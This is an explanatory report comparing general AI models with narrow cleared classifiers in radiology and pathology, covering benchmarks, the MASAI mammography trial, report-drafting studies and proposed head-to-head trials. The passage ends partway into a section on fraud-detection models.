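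GPT-5 averaged 95.2% on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam but only 43.7% on MRI scans of brain tumours, so its medical knowledge wasn't the problem. The team had even used outlines of each tumour to pick three slices through its centre. A radiologist sees many more slices, though, and having only three may have held the model back. *Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing medical models for similarly reducing a CT or MRI volume to low-quality flat slices and discarding contrast in the grey tones that matters for diagnosis.

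### Newer models, same weakness

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times. *ABRA*, a benchmark from May 2026, tested newer models as agents that operate a radiology image viewer. Some tasks came in two versions. In one, the agent received the correct findings and only had to record or grade them. In the other, it had to find them in the images itself. The scores below measure the task's outcome, and 1 is perfect.

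| Model | BI-RADS grade, findings supplied | BI-RADS grade, images only | Marking findings, supplied | Marking findings, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Most of these models could run the software and apply the grading rules almost perfectly, but they failed when they had to read the images themselves. Gemini 3 Pro, the exception, made many mistakes even when it was given the findings.

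More thinking time seems unlikely to fix this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on simple everyday questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. None of the questions were about scans, but the pattern matches ABRA's.

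These results are encouraging for the combined systems described in the last section, in which a classifier reads the image and a language model does the rest. But ABRA supplied correct findings, and a real classifier would sometimes make mistakes.

The evidence counts against replacing a classifier with an off-the-shelf chatbot, but it doesn't apply directly to a general model that its maker has fine-tuned for one job. Aidoc's cleared triage software, which contains such a model, ranked scans almost perfectly in the company's own tests.

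### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, is the test that best tracks the progress of off-the-shelf models. The first version, from September 2025, had 50 difficult cases on CT, MRI and X-ray. The lab kept the cases private to keep them out of models' training data. Each reader, human or model, had to name the diagnosis, and experts marked the answers without knowing whose they were.

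On the 50 cases in Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees scored 45%, and the best model tested, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, the lab ran the same cases on Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. It scored 51% through its web interface and, with more reasoning, averaged 57% over three runs (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

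One of the cases it got right was acute appendicitis. GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix, considered Crohn's disease and settled on a bowel obstruction in which one part of the gut slides into another. Gemini found the appendix, described its swollen wall and ruled out several similar conditions. (Appendicitis is also one of the 11 findings on Aidoc's list. Aidoc's test and this single hard case are not comparable, but it is striking that an ordinary target for a fixed-list product could defeat GPT-5, the top scorer in the lab's September test.)

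With only 50 cases, the ranking is less secure than the headline. Gemini led the trainees by three cases, and its three runs ranged from 26 to 30 correct. But its lead over GPT-5 is too large to attribute to chance.

By July 2026 the lab had tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on a second version with 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new scoring, in which each reader rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". High-confidence answers earn full points if correct and lose as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

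The maximum is 2,000 points, or ten per case. Suppose a model knows the right diagnosis in 80 cases. If it answers all 200 with full confidence, it gets 800 − 1,200 = −400 points. If it answers those 80 and declines the rest, it gets 800. In general, a reader who stakes c points on an answer with a probability p of being right can expect

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1)

so answering pays only when p is above one half.

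The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly equal to the radiologists', but lost points for wrong answers given with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing which cases to pass to a human. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine were worst at this. They attempted nearly every case and were often confident in wrong answers, so medical training alone did not teach models when to pass a case to a human.

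The new score is a clear improvement for anyone deciding whether to trust a model alone with a scan. But if lower confidence shrinks gains and losses equally, a reader with a 55% chance of being right does best by claiming full confidence, just like one with a 95% chance. The score then rewards a model for separating answers that are more likely right than wrong from those that aren't, but not for the more precise estimate of confidence that a radiologist would want.

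RadLE 2.0 is the most informative recent result, and the lab plans to keep adding models. In under a year, the raw accuracy of general models rose from far below that of radiologists to nearly the same level. No test of comparable quality has compared the general models of late 2026 with a cleared narrow classifier.

### Why a hard exam is a poor guide to screening

Most narrow classifiers could not take RadLE, because they can only choose from a short list of answers and the test draws its answers from all of radiology. A RadLE score also doesn't reliably predict how well a general model would do a classifier's job.

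Datta and colleagues call their cases "spectrum biased", meaning that they deliberately chose difficult ones. Every case has something to diagnose, whereas in a screening programme the right answer for almost everyone is that nothing is wrong. In the mammography trial described below, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or in the following two years.

At that prevalence, a small drop in specificity causes many more false alarms. About 52,600 women in the trial's AI group had no cancer, so a specificity of 98.5% means about 790 false alarms, while 95% would mean about 2,630. A model could name every rare disease in RadLE and still flag thousands of healthy women for further tests. A low exam score doesn't rule out good screening either. A model that confuses two rare bone tumours may still be good at spotting a suspicious lump, because screening involves the same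 question every time and leaves room to tune a threshold.

### The mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial, is the best evidence for a narrow classifier in any branch of radiology. It tested ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara 1.7.0, which gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is normal practice in Europe.

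The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive, and their number is a much better test of screening than agreement with a panel of experts. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), and the raw counts are in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

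| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper end is just under 1.20, the AI met this standard. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show a reduction. News outlets, including ecancer, nevertheless reported that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%.

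Screening found more cancers in the AI group, and the rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but roughly half of that rise could come from cancers that had no counterpart in the control group's total. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain some of the extra 65. Others were probably tumours that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the next screening, and a few might never have caused any harm. Removing 65 from both the AI group's screen-detected cancers and its total leaves 273 ÷ 355, a sensitivity of 77%.

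AI still cut radiologists' reading work by 44% with no loss of specificity, and the trial ruled out a large increase in missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI this way.

MASAI tested one product, with one type of mammography machine, in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. At least one of them read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The study also doesn't show that a narrow model is better than a general one for this task, because it didn't test a general model. It does provide randomized evidence for narrow classifiers, based on cancers that patients later developed, and nobody has yet produced comparable evidence for a general model in radiology.

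### Drafted reports

The best evidence for general models comes from drafting reports, which narrow classifiers can't do. At Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, radiologists used a generative model to draft X-ray reports during ordinary care between November 2023 and April 2024. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 readings that used a draft with similar ones that did not. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient with drafts. Other radiologists who reviewed the finished reports found no change in accuracy or text quality.

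A later Northwestern study covered 52,230 CT scans, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* reports that reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter. Radiologists could choose whether to use each AI draft, and if they tended to use them for simple scans, the result would overstate how much time the drafts save. Neither study assigned scans at random. The time saved is not comparable with MASAI's 44%, most of which came from dropping the second reader.

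The Northwestern team also tested its model on a narrow classifier's task, finding collapsed lungs that needed treatment. On 97,651 X-rays, the model found them quickly and, by the team's account, with high accuracy. The team did not run a cleared collapsed-lung detector on the same X-rays, so the results don't show how the two compare.

Other studies suggest that drafts change what radiologists see as well as how fast they write. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes an experiment in which five radiologists looked for abnormalities on chest X-rays with and without drafts.

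| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest reader | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
| Specificity, lowest to highest reader | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

With the drafts, the lowest sensitivity among the five radiologists rose by 17 points, which benefits patients whose X-rays would have gone to that reader. But the highest specificity fell by six points. The drafts made the radiologists perform more alike, and the one who had raised the fewest false alarms seems to have raised more.

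Less experienced readers may benefit most from AI drafts. In the prospective study reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray separately, one with a draft and one without. Reports written with drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and agreement (4.30 against 4.14). The differences are statistically clear but fairly small. A senior radiologist corrected every report before anyone used it.

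The drafts by themselves are still worse than radiologists' reports. Mall and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, with 117 cases and 2,840 ratings. Raters found 65.4% of the drafts from Harrison.Rad 1, the company's earlier model, clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. They found about one in five of the radiologists' reports unacceptable, so either radiologists write many poor reports or the raters disagreed about what counts as acceptable. Either explanation makes it harder to say how good a draft has to be.

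Some studies test the two kinds of tool together. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) found large reductions in reporting time for chest X-rays when a hospital used AI both to sort the queue and to help write the reports. This is useful to a hospital considering buying both tools, but it can't show which one saved the time.

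Companies report bigger effects on accuracy than the Northwestern team found. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 scans, in which clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on chest X-rays. Yesil gives no starting rate, and a 45% fall from 10% of reports would prevent five times as many discrepancies as a 45% fall from 2%. The preliminary figures that Hall reported in March for Cognita's system are also the company's own. In an interview featured in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler of Cognita's parent company again described robust efficiency gains. The companies' numbers may well hold up, but hospitals have less reason to rely on them than on MASAI's results.

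There is good evidence that both classifiers and general models help radiologists, but nearly every study used radiologists without AI as the comparison. A hospital that already owns a good classifier needs to know whether a general model would do better than that classifier. Comparing results across the two sets of studies can't answer this, because they cover different diseases, patients and outcomes.

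### The head-to-head trial

A two-stage mammography trial could settle how the two kinds of system compare on at least one task. In the first stage, a narrow classifier and a general model would both score the same women's mammograms, and nobody would act on the scores. The makers would lock both systems beforehand and set thresholds that flag the same share of women. The images would have to come from ordinary screening at hospitals that supplied neither company with training data. Researchers would then follow the women for two years, so that cancers both systems missed would also count.

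Since both systems see the same images, this stage can be fairly small. The approximate number of cancers it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ m²

where d is the share of cancers that only one of the two systems flags, and m is the largest loss of sensitivity that doctors would accept. The two constants correspond to a 95% confidence interval and an 80% chance of success if the systems are in fact equally good. With d at 15% and m at 5 percentage points, n is about 470. At MASAI's rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that takes about 60,000 women.

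The second stage would randomly assign women to one system or the other, with radiologists reading the images in both groups. Only this stage would show whether radiologists catch a general model's mistakes as reliably as a classifier's. A trial about the size of MASAI could compare cancers found, false alarms and reading time, but comparing interval cancers would take a much larger one. If the two systems were equally good, ruling out a 20% increase in interval cancers with the same 80% chance of success would require about 470 cases in each group, or roughly 600,000 women in total. MASAI ruled out a 20% increase with 106,000 women, partly because its estimate favoured the AI.

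Researchers should also test how well the radiologists read images without AI before and after the trial. The Decoder cites a Polish study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they got used to it and 22.4% afterwards. A general model that drafts the whole report could affect more skills than a detector for one disease.

Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)*, a registered trial of report drafting, has much of the design needed for this comparison. In the first phase, each radiologist reads the same old chest CTs twice, once with a draft and once without, in random order and with a gap in between. The second phase takes place in live practice. As planned, the trial can only show whether drafts are better than no drafts. Adding a third condition, in which radiologists get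 flags from narrow detectors and write the report themselves, would make it a test of replacement.

A comparison on chest X-rays would need a better reference than another reading of the same X-ray. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, chose emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT on the same day. Many things that can't be seen on an X-ray are visible on CT, so researchers can use it to settle disagreements between the two systems without relying on either.

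Any long trial risks testing a product that hospitals no longer use. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, by which time Transpara 1.7.0 was an old version. The jump from 30% to 57% on RadLE in two months suggests that general models change even faster. A new version could score all 60,000 mammograms from the first stage without another two-year wait, but this works only while the images stay out of every company's training data.

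## Pathology: general slide models and cleared cancer detectors

In 2024, researchers tested an FDA-authorized narrow classifier and a detector built on a general model on the same pathology slides, a small version of the comparison that radiology lacks. The evidence in pathology is otherwise thinner than in radiology, partly because the FDA had authorized only nine pathology devices by the end of 2025. A microscope slide is also far too large for most models to process at once, so software design matters more than for an X-ray.

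### From billions of pixels to one score

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of stained tissue on glass. At a scanner's 40× setting, each pixel covers about 0.25 µm, so a piece of tissue 20 mm by 15 mm takes up 80,000 × 60,000 pixels, or 4.8 billion. Software cuts this image into square tiles. At half the magnification, the image would yield about 4,600 tiles, each 512 pixels wide.

A tile encoder then turns each tile into a list of numbers that describes it. An aggregator combines these lists into one summary of the slide and converts the summary into a score.

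The pooling step is harder than it looks. Suppose a tiny tumour fills four of the 4,600 tiles, and that each cancerous tile scores 0.95 and each healthy one 0.02. The average over the slide is 0.021, almost the same as for a healthy slide. Taking the highest score would catch the tumour, but if one healthy tile in 10,000 scored high by mistake, 37% of healthy slides would get a false flag. Many aggregators therefore learn how much attention to give each tile:

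slide summary = Σ aᵢ × fᵢ

where fᵢ is the list of numbers for tile i, and aᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Developers can train such a model with only a diagnosis for each slide, without outlining any tumours. This is called multiple-instance learning.

Narrow and general systems differ mainly in the encoder. A general slide model is an encoder trained on unlabelled slides from many tissues, so developers need to train only a small aggregator for each new task. The resulting system still produces a score that is compared with a threshold, so the usual measures apply.

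### Paige Prostate

The narrow classifier in the 2024 comparison was Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in needle biopsies of the prostate. The FDA granted its De Novo request in September 2021, and Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the decision summary. The software labels each slide suspicious or not suspicious, and on a suspicious slide it marks the point most likely to be cancer. It doesn't grade or measure the tumour. The pathologist has to read the whole slide and choose a diagnosis before displaying the software's result.

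Paige trained the software on 33,543 slides from one US site and locked it before testing. On 728 slides from different patients, it had a sensitivity of 94.5% (294 of 311) and a specificity of 94.0% (392 of 417). The sensitivity test was fairly strict, because about half of the tumours were no larger than 0.5 mm and a correctly flagged slide counted as a miss if the mark was in the wrong place. Misplaced marks accounted for 8 of the 17 misses.

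False flags are a bigger concern. Specificity was 96.7% on slides from the site that supplied the training data, but 91.9% on slides from 217 other sites. The FDA's summary attributes the false flags to blur, pen marks and other artefacts, and suggests that differences in patients and slide preparation may explain the gap. The other hospitals had sent their slides to the main site for an expert opinion, so those slides may also have been harder. A biopsy often produces 12 or more samples. If each of 12 samples had one slide and errors were independent, a specificity of 94% would give a man without cancer a 52% chance of at least one false flag.

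In the reader study, 16 pathologists judged 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer, first without the software and immediately afterwards with it. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant they wanted more tests or another opinion. The study counted deferrals as positive. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4), while specificity hardly changed (88.4% to 89.5%).

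Most of this gain came from deferrals. With the software, pathologists changed "no cancer" to "defer" on an average of 6.2% of the cancer slides and to "cancer" on only 1.6%. One generalist improved by 24 points from a low baseline of 73.1%, while the two specialists gained 2.9 points on average. The study had no group that reviewed the slides a second time without the software, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

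The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%. A man with prostate cancer often has it in several samples, so a pathologist who misses it on one slide may see it on another. When in doubt, pathologists also order special stains, which the study did not allow. The FDA noted in its announcement that the study had not measured the effect on final diagnoses.

MedTech Dive reported better results from an independent test on 1,876 slides, with a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 99.3%. The test also found problems with poor-quality images. At that specificity, the chance of at least one false positive across 12 slides would be only 8%. NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments and technology, judged the evidence low to moderate in November 2021, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*.

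### Virchow against the specialists

Virchow is a general slide model from Paige and Microsoft Research. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues trained it on about 1.5 million unlabelled slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and then trained an aggregator to detect cancer in any tissue (*A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, 2024). This detector had an AUC of 0.950 across nine common and seven rare cancers, and 0.937 on the rare ones alone. At a sensitivity of 95%, its specificity was 72.5%, so it would flag more than a quarter of the samples without cancer.

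The researchers compared it with three of Paige's specialised products. All the differences in AUC below are statistically significant.

| Task | AUC, general-model detector | AUC, Paige product | Labelled samples from that tissue, detector | Labelled samples, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.980 | 0.995 | 2,829 | 66,713 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.992 | 1,626 | 44,588 |
| Large breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1,441 | 8,150 |

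On prostate tissue, the general-model detector ranked 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order, four times as many as Paige Prostate. But its training set had only 4% as many labelled prostate samples and none of the enrichment and label checks that Paige used for its products. A pathologist reviewed the detector's misses across tissues and found that 45.2% were samples with only small areas of tumour. Busy pathologists most need help with these samples, which made up about half of the cancers in the FDA's tests of Paige Prostate.

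The general model did better on rare variants. Its detector beat the breast product overall and the specialised product on two of four lymphoma variants, although none of the models had trained on cancers of this kind. A detector trained on many cancers seems to learn something about abnormal tissue that one trained only on prostate cancer doesn't. But the sets of rare cases were small, and the detector was much weaker on some rare cancers, with an AUC of 0.875 for cervical cancer and 0.841 for bone cancer.

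Paige helped develop both sides of this comparison, so it had no obvious reason to make its own products look bad. The study probably tested a later version of Paige Prostate than the one the FDA authorized, since the tested version was trained on 66,713 tissue blocks, about twice the number of slides in the FDA's record. The study also compared the detectors only by AUC, but a hospital would need to know how many cancers each one misses at the threshold it will use.

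These results are more than two years old. *Deep Learning Image Processing Models in Dermatopathology* describes a newer Paige detector built on Virchow's successor, which was trained on over three million slides from more than 40 tissue types. A better encoder could well close the 0.015 gap on prostate cancer, although Vorontsov and colleagues saw diminishing returns from adding training data.

### A ten-year forecast from a biopsy

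In July 2025 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the risk that a patient's prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body or kill him within ten years. The decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a locked algorithm that extracts features from biopsy slides using self-supervised learning, the technique behind general slide models. The software combines the features into a raw score, which two cut-offs sort into low, intermediate or high risk. The summary doesn't describe the feature extractor as a general model, so the product is evidence only that the technique can work inside a fixed-output device.

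Artera trained the algorithm on patient outcomes, including 1,133 cases of distant spread, and tested it on 886 men from three US sites.

| Risk group | Men | Cases of distant spread | Estimated 10-year risk of spread (95% CI) | Estimated 10-year risk of death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5%) | 10.2% |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8%) | 1.1% |
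| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6%) | 0.6% |

(The estimated risks are higher than simple division would give because they allow for men whose follow-up ended early.)

This test has the advantage of not depending on pathologists agreeing about an image. But the last column is based on only 13 deaths. Only 72 of the men were African American, and for those in the low-risk group the estimated risk of spread was 9.0% (interval 1.3% to 26.3%). The summary also doesn't compare the software with the risk groups that doctors already assign, so it doesn't show how much the software adds to them.

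The FDA authorized a change control plan that lets Artera add other cleared scanners after testing them. This testing matters because, when three laboratories scanned samples from the same 52 patients, the estimated risk of spread varied between sites by as much as 12.3% of its own value. An estimate of 5% would typically move by about 0.6 percentage points, which is small for one patient but could matter near a cut-off.

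### Which hospital did the slide come from?

Laboratories use different stains, preparation methods and scanners, and general slide models pick up these differences along with the biology. A detector built on such a model can then predict cancer from which hospital a slide came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply half the training slides, and 80% of the slides from one show cancer but only 20% from the other. A detector that learned only to recognize the hospital could be right on 80% of these slides, but it would be useless at a third hospital.

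De Jong and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). For each image, they found the 50 most similar images according to the model and compared two counts:

Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same hospital

If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, with some possibly counted in both groups, the index is 0.75. An index below 1 means that the hospital has more influence than the cancer type on which images the model treats as similar. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1.

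*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that researchers could predict the hospital from the encoder's output with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of those models. That alone might be harmless, since an aggregator could learn to ignore the hospital, but the researchers traced the errors in classifying cancers to misleading similarities between slides from the same hospital.

Later studies found similar results. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly slides from each hospital cluster together, and the results correlated with the Robustness Index. Kömen and colleagues, as summarized in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested 20 models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a different scale where 1 is full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), so more data seems to help but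 not to solve the problem.

Kömen and colleagues also combined two corrections, adjusting the colours of every slide to a common standard and adjusting the encoder's output to remove differences between hospitals. Accuracy still fell from one hospital to another. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead retrains the encoders themselves, covering ten models and using a benchmark with slides from 34 medical centres. A model can group slides less by hospital and still miss cancers at a new one, so even after a large improvement in the index, its cancer detection would need to be checked at new hospitals.

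This evidence doesn't clearly favor narrow classifiers. The robustness studies tested general models, so they don't show that a narrow encoder would have a weaker hospital signature. Paige Prostate is narrow, and it produced more false positives on slides from outside institutions. A fixed list of outputs doesn't remove the hospital's influence, because that influence enters before the software calculates a score.

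### Chat models and pathology assistants

Some systems answer questions about tissue in words. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared two general chat models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the pathology assistant PathChat+ and with 31 pathologists. The benchmark covers 130 diagnoses in 300 cases from six countries. For 115 of the cases, one expert in the relevant field and three non-experts answered the same questions as the models. The questions ranged from naming the organ to giving a diagnosis.

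One question was whether the images showed a tumour, benign or malignant. The table gives the results for these 115 cases, along with accuracy on a multiple-choice question written for each case.

| | Sensitivity for tumours | Specificity | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| PathChat+ | 98.7% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
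| Non-experts | 95.3% | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Experts | 97.5% | 91.7% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the tumours, while Gemini reported a tumour in half of the tumour-free cases. Neither model gave a score, so a hospital couldn't correct these tendencies by setting a threshold. GPT-5's errors look especially dangerous because it called 33.5% of malignant lesions benign across the full benchmark.

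PathChat+ showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on four of six tasks, compared with two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. This does not show that it matched them. Only 36 of the 115 cases had no tumour, and the experts judged 33 of these correctly while PathChat+ judged 28 correctly. The study was too small to tell whether a gap of that size was due to chance.

No model reached expert level on rare cancers. The models had to name the cancer, whereas Virchow's detector only had to flag it. Lems and colleagues scored the diagnoses with software that compares the meaning of two phrases. Experts scored 0.96 on the rare cancers, PathChat+ 0.88 and non-experts 0.80. This method can give partial credit to a wrong diagnosis worded like the right one, even if the treatment would be completely different.

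The benchmark also left out much of what a narrow detector does, such as finding half a millimetre of cancer among billions of pixels. Pathologists had already chosen the important areas of each slide, and no image was larger than 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. The results for the general models date from September 2025, and newer versions may do much better. Lems and colleagues keep the correct answers private, so others can run new models on the same cases.

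### Probabilities for listed answers

PathoJev (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a decision model that takes a whole slide and returns a probability for each listed option. It connects a general tile encoder to a language model. The software averages neighbouring tiles on a 32 × 32 grid, leaving about 500 summaries for a typical slide. The language model processes these summaries together with the question and its options.

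The smaller version of PathoJev averaged 77.2% accuracy on three whole-slide benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for SlideChat, a model that writes its answers. Because SlideChat differs in other ways, Zhang and colleagues also trained a text-writing version of their own model on the same data, which averaged 75.7%. PathoJev's average advantage over that version was 1.5 points, but the difference was clearly larger than chance on only one benchmark. PathoJev was also three times as fast. Limiting the model to listed answers did not obviously reduce accuracy in this case.

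The probabilities are useful for deciding which answers to check. Keeping only the 80% of answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy on WSI-Bench from 90.4% to 97.0%. But the model did surprisingly well on the same questions without seeing the slide.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with the slide | Accuracy without it | Calibration error with the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA | 65.4% | 58.7% | 6.7 points |
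| WSI-Bench | 90.4% | 80.3% | 2.0 points |
| SlideBench-TCGA | 75.9% | 63.9% | 2.2 points |

Much of the accuracy could therefore come from the wording of the questions and options. The same could be true of the low calibration errors, because a model can be well calibrated about guesses it makes from the text.

Zhang and colleagues ran two better checks that kept the wording the same and changed only the slide. When asked to grade the tumours on 40 slides, PathoJev was right 80% of the time with the slides and 5% without them. The larger check used pairs of slides and a statement that was true of only one slide in each pair. PathoJev gave the statement a higher probability for the correct slide 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure isn't directly comparable with Virchow's AUC of 0.950, because the statements were harder to judge than whether cancer was present, and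 software had derived the labels from reports without a manual check. It is still far below the accuracy a hospital would want before relying on the answers.

Averaging neighbouring tiles could also hide a very small tumour. A finer grid is not an easy solution because it lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues tried it on an earlier version.

### A test on new hospitals

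Defenders of narrow classifiers can point out that Paige Prostate ranked prostate samples better than a general-model detector did, and that the FDA's record includes a study with pathologists. Supporters of general models can point out that the general-model detector came close with far fewer labels, covered many other tissues and did better on rare variants. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support using a general encoder inside a fixed-output detector much more than using a chat model that answers questions about slides.

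A direct test could reuse the first stage of the proposed mammography trial. The current Paige Prostate and a detector built on a recent general model would score the same biopsies. The samples should come from consecutive patients at perhaps 30 hospitals new to both systems, and pathologists could use special stains to settle the diagnosis. By the same formula, if the systems disagreed on 5% of cancer slides and doctors would accept a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity, the study would need about 980 cancers, each from a different man. It should report results for small tumours separately and count false flags per man as well as per slide.

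Researchers could measure the hospital's effect by cutting several neighbouring slices from each of 100 tissue samples and sending them to different laboratories for staining and scanning. The tissue would be nearly identical, so large changes in a system's score would mostly reflect the laboratory. Comparing these changes would show whether general models depend on the hospital more than narrow ones do. Rare variants would need a separate international collection, because even 980 consecutive cancers would include very few of them.

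If the general-model detector found small tumours as well as Paige Prostate does, and its scores varied no more between laboratories, a hospital would have little reason to keep a separate prostate product. If it did worse only on small tumours, the hospital could keep Paige Prostate for prostate biopsies and use the general model for tissues that have no specialised detector.

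## Fraud detection: transaction models without a premarket regulator

A bank doesn't need a regulator's permission to replace the model that checks its card payments, and it can try a new one on millions of payments a day. Fraud detection should therefore be an easy place to show that general models work. Several payment companies have built such models and report large gains, but mostly as percentage improvements without a baseline. The evidence is also much better for models trained on payments than for language models trained on text.

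### The tree ensembles that banks use now

The usual fraud classifier is an ensemble of decision trees. A tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the amount is over $500 and whether the card has been used at this shop before, and each path through the questions ends in a number. With gradient boosting, the standard method, software builds the trees one after another, training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model adds up the trees' numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs for this. According to *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), they are common in industry because they perform well and can process many payments with little delay.

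The trees need useful inputs, called features, which engineers compute from the raw records, such as how many payments were made with the card in the past hour or how the amount compares with the cardholder's average. Some features describe links between accounts. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), the number of different people who had sent money to the receiving account was the ninth most influential of 79 features.

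Scoring is fast. The models in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) had 500 trees and checked a payment against at most seven questions in each, or 3,500 in total. This took 3.3 to 4.5 microseconds per payment on a laptop without a graphics processor (GPU).

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system at a European retail bank. It checks about 4.2 million card payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. The bank allows 200 milliseconds per payment, including computing the features and generating an explanation. If a payment scores above a threshold, the system either blocks it or sends it to an analyst. In testing, the system caught 83% of fraud, and 71% of its flags were correct. If those rates hold in live traffic, it would catch about 2,790 of 3,360 frauds a day and raise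 about 1,140 false alarms.

### A million payments

Fraud researchers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Suppose a bank processes a million payments, 0.1% of them fraudulent. A model with 80% recall catches 800 of the 1,000 frauds. If it also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, it raises 4,995 false alarms, and only about 14% of its flags are correct.

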